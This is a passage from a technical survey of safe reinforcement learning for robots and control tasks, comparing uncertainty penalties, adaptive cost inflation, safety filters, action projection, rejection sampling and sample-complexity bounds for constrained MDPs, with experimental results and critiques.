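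Disagreement between networks can also be high in places that aren't dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, added a penalty for disagreement to a planner that steered a robot among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and the collision rate rose from 26% to 34%. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable areas, which in narrow corridors could be close to obstacles. A small network trained on records of past collisions reduced the rate to 14%, and a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%.

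These results apply to tasks where the robot can't observe everything relevant. Wang notes that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results when the robot observes the full state and moves smoothly. The planner's objective also included only distance to the goal and the uncertainty penalty, with no predicted collision cost. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for a cost estimate, but it doesn't test whether using both would help.

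### CAP: adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

CAP, the method from Ma and colleagues, does add uncertainty to a cost estimate. It replaces the predicted cost c of each step with

c + κu

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the next state and κ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Suppose the limit is 1, plan A has a predicted cost of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and plan B has 0.4 and 0.5. With κ = 1, both plans pass. With κ = 2, B's inflated cost is 1.4 and only A passes. With κ = 5, neither passes.

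For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues derive a value of u proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. With high probability, any policy that meets the limit on cost inflated by this u also meets the limit on real cost. A slightly larger u extends this guarantee to every policy during training.

The guaranteed value is usually too large to use. On a grid with 64 squares and four actions, at 95% confidence, the formula gives u = √(79/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given action on a given square. The error can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative until the agent has tried every action on every square about 80 times. Ma and colleagues collected 15,000 steps in their grid experiment, an average of 59 for each action on each square. They acknowledge that the full penalty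 may leave no feasible policy.

In practice, CAP therefore adjusts κ after each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d))

Here J_c is the observed cost and α is a step size. This update has the same form as the Lagrange multiplier's, but it changes how strictly the planner tests plans rather than the weight on cost in the objective. If the observed cost is above the limit, the model has underestimated the cost and κ rises.

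On 100 random grids, CAP never exceeded the cost limit in 30 rounds of training. With κ fixed at zero, an average of 10 of the 30 policies exceeded it. Fixing κ at 0.1 reduced the average to 0.7 but also lowered the return from 0.50 to 0.45, while CAP's return was 0.49. CAP used an adjusted penalty instead of the one covered by the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CAP will stay within the limit.

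They also tested CAP with neural networks on two harder tasks. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had to keep its total speed cost within 152 per episode. In a racing game with camera images, the car was never supposed to skid. The table gives the return and cost at the end of training, and the number of training episodes that broke the limit.

| κ | HalfCheetah: return | Cost | Episodes over limit | Racing: return | Cost | Episodes over limit |
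|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adjusted by CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 2 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP kept the cost just below the limit and got a third more reward than the best fixed κ that met the limit. A κ of 10 ruled out almost all movement. The racing result is less clear, since a fixed κ of 1 led to a third as many violations as CAP but much less reward. The cost limit there was zero, so κ could not fall. CAP can also detect that κ is too low only from violations, or at least from costs near the limit.

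### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite set of models that are all plausible given the data, and require the policy to be safe in each one. If f_1 to f_M are the sampled models, the constraint is

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

where Δ is a safety margin. The models come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible functions and narrows it as data arrive.

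The guarantee requires the number of sampled models, M, to be large enough that at least one is very likely to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics in every state. A policy that is safe in all the sampled models is safe in that one, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between that model and the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes during training then keeps its expected cost within d.

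The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The true dynamics differ from a known starting model by a smooth function whose size has a known bound, B.
- At least one policy is known to be safe, with room to spare, under all the dynamics that are plausible at the start.

The last assumption ensures that the agent always has a feasible policy, as long as Δ is smaller than the spare room. But Δ grows with the square of the episode length, so long episodes require a very small ζ, which requires more samples.

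The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For n variables and a failure probability of δ, it is roughly

M ≈ ln(1/δ) × exp(n(B²/2 + φ))

where φ rises as ζ gets smaller. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, two state variables require about 1,200 models and four require about 490,000.

The experiments used 30 models. The policies stayed within the limit in every episode of five training runs on each of two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The planner treated the constraint as soft, subtracting a fixed penalty for any excess cost in each model, and used a faster sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover.

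For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which removes the guarantee. They tested this version on a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. After learning from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, the car stayed within its cost limit, which allowed minor contact with the tyres, for 75 episodes in each of three runs. A version that used the average prediction had higher costs. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

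### Younger's comparison of sampling and convex programming

The remedies so far change how a planner judges a plan. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, instead changes how it searches. A sampler such as CEM uses the constraint only to rank plans that it has already drawn. Successive convex programming (SCP) uses the slope of the constraint to work out how to make a plan safer:

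1. Start from a complete plan.
2. Replace the learned dynamics, reward and constraint with straight-line approximations around that plan.
3. Solve this simpler problem exactly for a better plan nearby. The solver may break a constraint, but at a high price.
4. Accept the new plan if the full model confirms enough of the predicted improvement. Otherwise, try a smaller change.
5. Repeat until the plan barely changes, or for at most 40 rounds.

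The approximations work only if the networks' slopes change gradually, so Younger built the networks from smooth functions and limited how sharply their outputs could respond to their inputs.

The tasks were levels 1 and 2 of Point Goal, and any violation ended the episode. All the planners used the same world models, trained only on recorded trajectories (2,022 at level 1 and 3,442 at level 2). One network predicted the distance to the nearest unsafe contact. A plan passed if, at every step, it kept this predicted distance above a safety margin and didn't use up the remaining clearance too quickly.

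The samplers were CEM and MPPI, a similar method that gives better plans more weight when it refits the distribution. Both ranked plans that broke the constraint below safe ones. If every plan broke it, they ranked the plans by how far they did so. SCP started from the better of its previous plan and a plan from an MPPI search with 512 candidates per round. The samplers drew 65,536 candidates per round, 128 times as many, to use the same computing time as SCP.

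In the main comparison, SCP had violations in 21% of episodes and each sampler in 25%. With 240 matched pairs of episodes, the 95% interval for the difference from MPPI runs from 9 points in SCP's favour to 1.5 points against it. The interval for CEM is similar. The main comparison used two of the six models that planned ten steps ahead. Over all six, the differences were −0.1 and +0.7 points, so the study provides no good evidence that SCP is safer than sampling. SCP was clearly worse without a sampled start, with violations in 58% of episodes.

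SCP earned slightly more reward than CEM in the main comparison, and about as much as MPPI. Its advantage was larger with plans of 20 and 30 steps, where it earned 0.65 to 1.13 more than the samplers given the same computing time. There were too few violations at those lengths to compare safety. Each plan length also had its own world model, which may explain some of the differences between lengths.

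More samples did not clearly make the samplers safer. On level 1, increasing the candidates per round from 512 to 65,536 raised CEM's violation rate from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%. On level 2, the rates barely changed. The increase for CEM fits the selection effect, but each rate comes from 120 episodes, so it could be chance. Younger did find that every planner's predicted returns were too high by about 2, and that the error was no larger for SCP than for the samplers.

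### How wide the safety margin should be

A safety margin makes it less likely that an error in the predicted distance will let an unsafe plan pass the safety check. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a plan would just touch a hazard. With no margin, the plan passes the check half the time. With a margin of 0.1 metres it passes 16% of the time, and with 0.2 metres, 2%.

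Younger tested margins from 0 to 0.5 metres. The table shows SCP's violation rates in the two models from the main comparison, and the samplers' rates followed the same pattern.

| Margin | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 37% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 m | Between the two extremes | 13% |
| 0.5 m | 7% | 43% |

As the level 1 robot became safer, its reward fell from 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres to 0.6 with 0.5 metres. At level 2, the widest margin was more dangerous than no margin, and the average return was negative. The steady improvement at level 1 occurred in only one of the six models. In the other five, including the other two for level 1, the violation rate was lowest at 0.1 or 0.2 metres.

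A wide margin can fail because it leaves the robot nowhere to go. With a margin of 0.5 metres, each hazard blocks a circle with a radius of 0.7 metres and each vase blocks one of 0.8 metres. The 20 circles at level 2 have a total area of about 35 square metres, but the objects are spread over only 16 square metres. Even though the circles overlap and extend past the edges of this area, they can leave few gaps. With a margin of 0.1 metres, their total area is only 8 square metres.

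If every plan from the robot's position breaks the margin, the planner has to pick the least bad one. The margin then stops protecting the robot, because a plan that touches a hazard scores only slightly worse than one that narrowly misses it. The same thing happens when CAP's κ or the margin in sampling-based safe RL is too large. In each case, the margin or κ has to be large enough to cover the model's errors but not so large that the planner rejects every plan.

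### No safe plan, or too few samples?

A sampler's failure to find a safe plan doesn't show that none exists. If one plan in 100,000 were safe, a batch of 65,536 would still contain none about half the time. Drawing more plans can make a miss less likely but can't rule it out. This matters because the planner should keep searching if safe plans are merely rare, but should relax the margin or hand over control if there are none.

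If SCP converges to a plan that still breaks the constraint, there is probably no feasible plan nearby. This inference requires the penalty for breaking the constraint to be large enough, the same condition that makes a penalty exact. A very different plan, such as going round the other side of an obstacle, may still be feasible. As the margin widened from 0 to 0.5 metres, the share of steps where SCP converged to a plan that broke the constraint rose from 1% to 12% at level 1 and from 0% to 26% at level 2. The rise at level 2 coincided with the rise in violations.

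SCP can also confirm that a plan is feasible in the model and that no small change would improve it. With no margin, it did so on 97% of steps at level 1 and 81% at level 2. With the widest margin, these rates fell to 58% and 61%. On the remaining steps, it either reached the limit of 40 rounds or found no feasible plan nearby. For 30-step plans, it confirmed only 32%.

### Violations that the model predicted

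In Younger's study, most violations followed plans that the model had already flagged as unsafe, rather than plans that had wrongly passed the test. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a flagged plan. A violation followed a passing plan about once in 2,000 steps, and a flagged plan about once in 30. The planners executed flagged plans because they had found nothing better and had no fallback.

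SCP had only 12 violations without a warning in 720 episodes, and the samplers with equal computing time had 7 and 13. A perfect fallback could therefore have reduced SCP's violation rate to about 2%, assuming no later violations in the episodes it saved. This improvement is far larger than any difference between the planners.

A real fallback would achieve less. A warning within ten steps of a collision may come too late, as it often did for Recovery RL on the block task. About 29 in 30 flagged plans were not followed by a violation within ten steps, so a fallback that stopped the robot at every warning would often stop it needlessly. The robot would also need a safe way to start moving again.

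Younger proposes switching to a separate controller when SCP signals that no feasible plan is nearby, but did not evaluate this. The evidence is also narrow. The robot had only two controls, and Younger trained one model for each setting and ran each planner for 30 episodes at a time. Both tasks supplied distance measurements that the network could use to learn how close each hazard was. A safety test that learned only from rare collisions might miss more of them, and the separate controller can't respond to a danger that the test doesn't flag.

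## Training a policy with the safety filter in place

Running a safety filter during training prevents accidents but also changes what the agent learns. The reward depends on the action the filter executes, which may differ from the one the policy proposed. A policy can therefore earn high rewards while constantly proposing unsafe actions, and training may not discourage them.

### Action aliasing

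In the earlier steering example, where only commands between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe, projection changes commands of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.5. All three produce the same next state and reward, so the agent can't learn from experience that 0.6 is closer to the safe range than 0.9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

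Projection can be included in training in two ways. In one, the filter is part of the environment. If the agent proposes an action of 0.9 and the filter changes it to 0.5, the critic learns the value of proposing 0.9. This requires no change to the learning algorithm. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the policy outputs 0.5 and the critic evaluates only safe actions. The learning algorithm must then calculate how the projected action changes with the proposed one.

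Aliasing affects both designs when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always proposes the same action in a given state. Suppose the filter reduces every command above 0.5 to 0.5, the best command is 0.2, and the policy proposes 0.9. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives every command above 0.5 the same value, so its slope at 0.9 is zero, and so is the policy's gradient. With the filter in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed command of 0.5 points towards 0.2. However, changing the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 still produces 0.5, so the slope of the projection is zero. Training multiplies the two slopes, so the policy's gradient is also zero in this design.

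With several controls, only part of the gradient vanishes. If the agent also sets the throttle, and the throttle has no limit, the agent can still learn the best throttle while its steering is stuck. In general, the agent can learn to move along the edge of the safe set but gets no signal to move into its interior. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, the agent loses even more of the gradient.

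Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs, but they expect aliasing to be more harmful when the filter is in the policy. A learned critic is never perfectly accurate, so its errors may happen to create a slope towards the safe range. The projection's slope is calculated exactly, so aliasing always makes the gradient vanish.

The choice makes no difference for some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, which learn the value of each state instead of each action. They make a proposal more likely if it led to better results than expected, and those results, and therefore the updates, are the same wherever the designer puts the filter. Aliasing can still slow learning, but if some of the random proposals fall inside the safe range, the agent can compare them with the rest.

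### Penalising the distance to the executed action

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter changes an action:

w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, a steering command of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.16 and one of 0.6 gets 0.01, so the critic's value estimates rise towards the safe range again. Unlike the penalties in earlier sections, this one doesn't have to keep the policy safe, because the filter blocks unsafe actions whatever the value of w. A badly chosen weight can still slow learning or reduce reward.

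A penalty in the reward doesn't help when the filter is in the policy, because the penalty can still affect the policy only through the projection. Earlier researchers therefore added the squared distance from the proposed action to the safe set directly to the policy's training loss. This term pulls proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set, where the distance is zero, and it doesn't account for future interventions. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict the total future penalty from the proposed action. This critic's gradient bypasses the projection and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

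The experiments covered balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs per method. With TD3, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies, and no penalty, putting the filter in the environment worked about as well on the pendulum as putting it in the policy. On the other three tasks, putting it in the environment was clearly better, because several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

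Both remedies improved the second design on all four tasks. The extra critic worked better on the pendulum, the drone and the energy task. The direct distance loss worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best safe action is often at the edge of the safe set. On every task, at least one version matched or beat the first design with its own penalty. That comparison slightly favours the second design, because it uses the better of two remedies, each at its best of four weights. The second design also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

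With A2C, the penalty greatly improved returns on the pendulum and drone tasks and slightly improved them on the energy task. It slightly reduced returns in obstacle avoidance, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so penalising interventions works against the goal.

The pretrained network from Theile and colleagues avoids projection by converting every point in an abstract space into a feasible action. They train it to produce all feasible actions equally often. The task policy then chooses points in that space. If the network were perfect, every choice would give a feasible action, so the task policy could ignore the constraint.

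### ARAM: learning from rejected draws

When the system redraws a rejected action instead of projecting it, the agent executes an action that the policy itself sampled, so the critic can learn that action's true value. But if the system discards the rejected draws, the policy learns nothing from them and its acceptance rate may stay low. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) introduces ARAM, a method that turns rejected draws into training data. ARAM applies to limits that a program can check exactly before acting, such as a cap on the combined torque of a robot's motors.

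1. Draw an action from the policy and check it.
2. If it is feasible, execute it. Store the action, the reward and the next state as usual.
3. If it is infeasible, don't execute it. Store an imaginary step in which the robot stays in the same state, earns no reward and receives a penalty K. Then draw again.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and imaginary steps. The two kinds are in separate stores, so the designer can control the proportions.
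5. Keep separate estimates of future reward and future penalties, and combine them with two weights that add up to 1.
6. Pick new weights at random in each round and give them to the policy and critic as inputs, so that one network learns a policy for every pair of weights.

Step 3 makes a rejected action a self-loop, meaning it returns to the same state. Step 6 replaces a search over penalty weights. In the tests, Hung and colleagues used weights of 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for penalties.

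### Why the penalty can be small

Hung and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original problem is also the best for the modified one. If the best policy for the modified problem proposed an infeasible action in some state, it would return to the same state and propose the same action forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 and the weights above, its total score would be −1.

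If the policy instead takes any feasible action first, the worst it can do is earn nothing and get stuck in another loop on the next step, for a score of −0.99. The feasible action is therefore always better, and the best policy never proposes an infeasible one. A policy that proposes only feasible actions gets the same rewards in both problems, so both have the same best policy.

Any positive penalty on rejected actions is enough, because these actions earn no reward and make no progress, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh a gain from breaking the constraint. In tests on two tasks, penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar results.

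The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If the robot lost 1 point per step, acting forever would score −90 and staying in the loop only −1, so the best policy would be not to move. Hung and colleagues assume that the designer rescales rewards to between 0 and 1. The rescaling matters for three of their own tasks, where the reported returns are negative. In a task that can end early, adding a constant to every reward could change the best policy, because longer episodes would receive the constant more times.

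### ARAM's returns and acceptance rates

The experiments covered five simulated robot tasks, a communication network and two bike-sharing systems, with five training runs per method. The table gives the percentage of actions sampled from each policy that were feasible. SPre+, which builds on SAC as ARAM does, projects infeasible actions and penalises them. NFWPO uses repeated optimisation during training to find better feasible actions. FOCOPS is the constrained policy method described earlier, here with projection added.

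| Task | SPre+ | NFWPO | FOCOPS | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 40% | 99% | 22% | 99% |
| Hopper at a target speed | 60% | 94% | 32% | 80% |
| Reacher | 93% | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 97% | 59% | 78% |
| Ant | 29% | 99% | 26% | 100% |
| Communication network | 4% | 92% | 46% | 94% |
| Bike sharing, 3 stations | 28% | 73% | 45% | 72% |
| Bike sharing, 5 stations | 31% | 84% | 16% | 77% |

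NFWPO satisfied the constraint better than ARAM on four tasks, where it had a higher acceptance rate, but ARAM's learning curves show higher returns. ARAM also had higher returns than FOCOPS on every task, including 8,380 against 6,080 on HalfCheetah and 5,000 against 3,060 on Ant. On two tasks, Hung and colleagues also tried policies trained with a single fixed pair of weights, and none achieved both a high return and a high acceptance rate.

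These percentages describe proposed actions. During testing, every method used projection as a last step, so the executed actions always met the constraint. Each projection means solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem whose objective here is a squared distance. ARAM solved far fewer of these, mostly by a factor of 100 to 100,000, because it mostly redraws actions during training and its proposals usually pass. On the four robot tasks with reported times, it chose actions 1.3 to 3.2 times as fast as the next fastest method.

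If the acceptance rate were 72% in every state, the policy would need only about 1.4 draws per action on average. The rate probably varies between states, though, and a policy with a high average could still have a very low rate in a few difficult ones.

### An override compared with a Lagrangian penalty

ARAM combines a filter with a penalty. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares such a combination with a penalty alone. Its agent balances a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a drone moving in a vertical plane. At each decision, the agent chooses a control command and how long to hold it. Holding a command longer saves computing and communication but gives the system more time to drift.

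The filter predicts the tilt angle at the end of the interval. If the predicted angle is above a threshold, the filter replaces the command with one from a standard feedback controller and switches to the shortest interval. The Lagrangian version makes the same prediction but only subtracts a penalty, whose multiplier rises when violations exceed a budget of 1%. Both versions use DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action on a finite list.

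The table gives the average interval for each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. The violation rate is the percentage of executed steps with a tilt above the threshold.

| System | Filter: interval | Lagrangian: interval | Lagrangian: violations | Lagrangian: violations at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 8.0% | 43.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0% | 0.3% |
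| Drone | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.4% | 59.4% |

Haroon and colleagues report no violations for the filtered agents "by construction", but their proof is weaker than that phrase suggests. It covers a simplified linear model and shows that the backup controller never increases a combined measure of how far the system is from balance. One component of that measure, such as the tilt angle, can still grow for a while as the total falls. They acknowledge in an appendix that the proof doesn't directly guarantee that the angle stays below the threshold, so the evidence that it did comes from the tests.

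### How fair the comparison was to the penalty

The Lagrangian agent far exceeded its own 1% budget on two of the three systems, so a stricter standard doesn't explain its failure. But several features of the experiment made its task harder.

The filtered agent also lost 100 points for every override, so the experiment compares a filter plus a large fixed penalty with an adjustable penalty. If the update uses the violation rate, the Lagrangian multiplier could rise by at most 0.0099 per update with a step size of 0.01. Reaching 100 would then take at least 10,000 updates, even if every step were a violation.

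Haroon and colleagues also tried only one setting for the multiplier, although earlier experiments had shown how much such settings can matter. They gave the reward for long intervals a weight of 8 on the pendulum and 16 on the other two systems, values that worked well for the filtered agent. A large weight makes risking a violation more rewarding, which matters much more for an agent without a filter.

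The paper's test on a more complex drone, with 12 state variables, used SAC instead of DQN and gave a different result. The Lagrangian version had no violations and an average interval of about 0.311 seconds, compared with 0.302 for the filtered version. The 35.4% figure therefore applies to one multiplier setting with one learning algorithm, and a better-tuned penalty might have done much better.

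### FAITH: moving the penalty into the filter

FAITH, from Zhang and colleagues, removes the safety penalty from the task policy altogether and uses it to train the filter. It doesn't need a model of the system. It has four networks:

- A safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. The action counts as safe if the prediction is at most zero.
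- A backup policy looks for the action with the lowest predicted harm, which the critic needs for its own training.
- The filter takes the proposed action and outputs a corrected one.
- The task policy proposes actions, and PPO trains it on reward alone.

The filter learns to minimise

(size of the correction)² + λ max(0, Q + δ)

where Q is the critic's prediction for the corrected action and δ is a safety margin. The weight λ rises during training. When a safe action exists, the filter should make the smallest correction that satisfies the critic. When none exists, projection has no answer, but this formula still does. It favours the action with the lowest predicted harm, and the excess over the minimum is at most D²/λ, where D is the largest possible distance between two actions. For a single control from −1 to 1 and λ = 100, this is 0.04. The bound assumes that the filter minimises the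 formula exactly.

Zhang and colleagues show that a perfect filter would reduce reward no more than the constraint itself does. Such a filter never lets the agent leave the set of states from which safety is still possible, and never changes an action that would keep it there. It leaves any safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still find the best one. The result doesn't cover FAITH's learned filter, which can make mistakes.

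On the line task described earlier, where an object earns the most reward outside its safe zone, FAITH stayed safe from every feasible start. Its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the mathematically optimal controller. On the Safety Gym car task, FAITH was the only method with no violations.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of protected areas. The comparison filter used a simplified model of the robot's movement, and the table shows its results at three gain settings, with a higher gain making the filter less cautious. The researchers ran 4,096 episodes per task.

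| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | After a push: safe episodes | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified model, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified model, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Simplified model, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

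In the walking task, FAITH matched the most cautious filters on safety and a less cautious one on return. It had about ten fewer unsafe episodes out of 4,096 than a filter with a gain of 1. After a push, its lead in safety over a gain of 0 was small enough to be chance, and its return was about 30% lower because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area when it couldn't avoid a fall. Zhang and colleagues also showed this behaviour on a real humanoid, but didn't measure how often it succeeded.

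The FAITH paper leaves penalty-based methods out of the humanoid tests because they performed poorly, but it gives no numbers, so the measured comparison with penalties comes only from the two smaller tasks. FAITH also still requires choosing a penalty weight. Reducing the maximum λ to a quarter of its normal value lowered the share of safe episodes on the line task from 100% to 0.01%. The filter had learned to favour small corrections over safety, the same failure that occurs when a policy's penalty is too small. Doubling λ kept every episode safe and reduced reward only slightly.

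### Running the policy without its filter

A policy trained with a filter may be unsafe without it. In the steering example, a policy that proposes 0.9 is safe only as long as the filter reduces it to 0.5. FAITH's task policy has no safety term in its objective, so nothing directly discourages it from relying on the filter. A penalty for interventions discourages this reliance but usually doesn't eliminate unsafe proposals.

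None of these studies measured how often a policy trained with a filter commits violations once the filter is removed. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse. They trained the task policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards. On the car task, return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and safe episodes from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained with FAITH's finished filter in place did almost as well as the original, with a return of 18.5 and no violations. A policy therefore needs time to adapt to a filter, but the filter can work with a policy it wasn't trained with.

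Haroon and colleagues came closer to measuring how much the finished policy depends on the filter by testing a version without one. The average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on the drone. But they removed the filter from training as well, so the drop measures how much the filter helps the agent learn instead.

ARAM's acceptance rates give the nearest available estimate of how often a policy would take infeasible actions without a filter. With a rate of 78% on HalfCheetah, the policy would execute about 220 infeasible actions in a 1,000-step episode. For SPre+ on the communication network, with a rate of 4%, nearly every action would be infeasible. These estimates may be too low because the rates come from states that the agent reached with projection in place. Without projection, the agent could reach unfamiliar states where its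 proposals are worse.

A low intervention rate in familiar conditions is also weak evidence that a policy can do without its filter. If the filter never intervenes in a test, removing it wouldn't change those episodes, but it could change others. In Haroon and colleagues' tests under normal conditions, the filter overrode fewer than 0.4% of decisions on the pendulum and the cart. When they reduced the mass by 30% without retraining, it overrode about 30% on the pendulum and 14% on the cart. The pendulum stayed upright in all 100 episodes, but only with the filter's help.

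## Samples, violations and computing time

Running a policy without its filter saves computation at every decision but may cause more violations. Trade-offs like this are easy to miss, because papers often use words like "efficient" and "safe" for four different quantities:

- how many steps in the environment the agent needs to learn the task
- how many violations it commits while learning
- how often the finished agent commits violations
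- how much computation each decision takes

A method can commit few violations during training and many afterwards, or the reverse. Younger's planners learned entirely from recorded trajectories, so they committed no violations of their own while learning, but they often did once trained. On Point Goal 1, SPOWL committed about 66,500 violations during training but few afterwards.

The number of violations during learning is the number of steps multiplied by the violation rate. An agent that commits twice as many violations per step as another, but learns in a tenth of the steps, commits a fifth as many in total.

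### What rejection and penalties each affect

A penalty changes the training objective, so it affects how fast the agent learns and how many violations it commits during and after training. It adds no computation per decision, because the trained policy still needs only one pass through its network.

Rejection happens when the agent makes a decision, so it adds computation to every decision. If the test already works when training begins, rejection can prevent violations during training as well as afterwards. It can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of dangerous states it doesn't need to visit, but it can also slow learning by blocking useful experience.

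Rejected candidates use no environment steps if they are tested in a model. Robust CEM simulates about 4,000 eight-step plans before each action, or about 32,000 model steps per environment step. The original constrained CEM tested policies by running episodes in the environment, so every policy it rejected had already used environment steps and might have caused violations.

Safety critics like those in SQRL and Recovery RL need examples of violations to learn which actions are unsafe. A comparison that starts counting after this stage leaves out the samples and violations used to train the critic.

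Computing time matters most when decisions have a deadline. The race car that Vignola and colleagues used makes 60 decisions per second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds for each. DILLO's language model, which added at least 260 milliseconds per decision, would be more than 15 times too slow. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm selects a policy before each episode, so it can do most of its computation between episodes.

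### The Slater gap and the price of strict feasibility

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives precise bounds on how many samples an agent needs in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. It assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The paper considers two goals, relaxed and strict feasibility, which both require a reward within ε of the best feasible reward. The policy's expected cost may exceed the budget by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility.

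With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, the number of samples needed is roughly

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the Slater gap, the difference between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. In the three-route example, the budget is 0.2 and route C never causes a violation, so the gap is 0.2. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

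The sample bound for relaxed feasibility is the same as for a task with no constraint. Strict feasibility takes more samples, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on its bound in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost matters because the agent can only estimate costs, so it has to aim slightly below the budget to be confident of meeting it. Suppose the delivery robot's best route has a reward of 8 and an expected cost of 0.2, which is exactly the budget, and its only other route has a reward of 3. The robot lowers its target cost by 0.005 to allow for errors. If the other route has a cost of 0, the robot needs to take it on only 2.5% of trips, and the average reward falls by 0.125. If the other route has a cost of 0.19, the gap is only 0.01, so the robot has to take that route on half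 of all trips, and the average reward falls by 2.5.

To lose only 0.125 with the narrow gap, the robot would need a margin of 0.00025, which is 20 times smaller. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the smaller margin takes 400 times as many. If each trip has a 20% chance of one violation, the robot needs about 25,000 trips to estimate that chance to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, and about 10 million to estimate it to within 0.00025.

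A margin of Δ can reduce the reward by up to Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep the loss near ε, the agent has to estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Substituting this smaller error for ε in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound.

The strict bound is therefore 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one. The table shows this ratio for a finite task with γ = 0.99 and Safety Gym's standard budget, about 2.5 after discounting.

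| Safest policy's violations per 1,000 steps | Slater gap | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

These ratios describe the worst case, and an easy task may need far fewer samples. If the budget is zero, the gap is also zero, so the strict bound is infinite and uninformative.

Even a strictly feasible policy can still commit violations, because the budget limits only its expected cost.

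*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives similar bounds without a simulator, so the agent has to reach each state by acting, in episodes of H steps. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The bound for strict feasibility in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has ζ² in the denominator.

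Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use for robots, which have infinitely many states. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) gives a bound that depends instead on the number of features used to describe a state and action. The number of simulator queries its algorithm needs to achieve strict feasibility is polynomial in the number of features and proportional to 1/ε³. The theorem assumes that a weighted sum of the features closely approximates the value of every policy, which a designer can rarely check for a real robot.

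### Why ordinary regret can hide violations

The online algorithm from Liu, Li and Yang returns a random mixture of all the policies it used while learning. The mixture can be strictly feasible even if half of those policies exceeded the constraint budget, as long as the other half were far enough below it.

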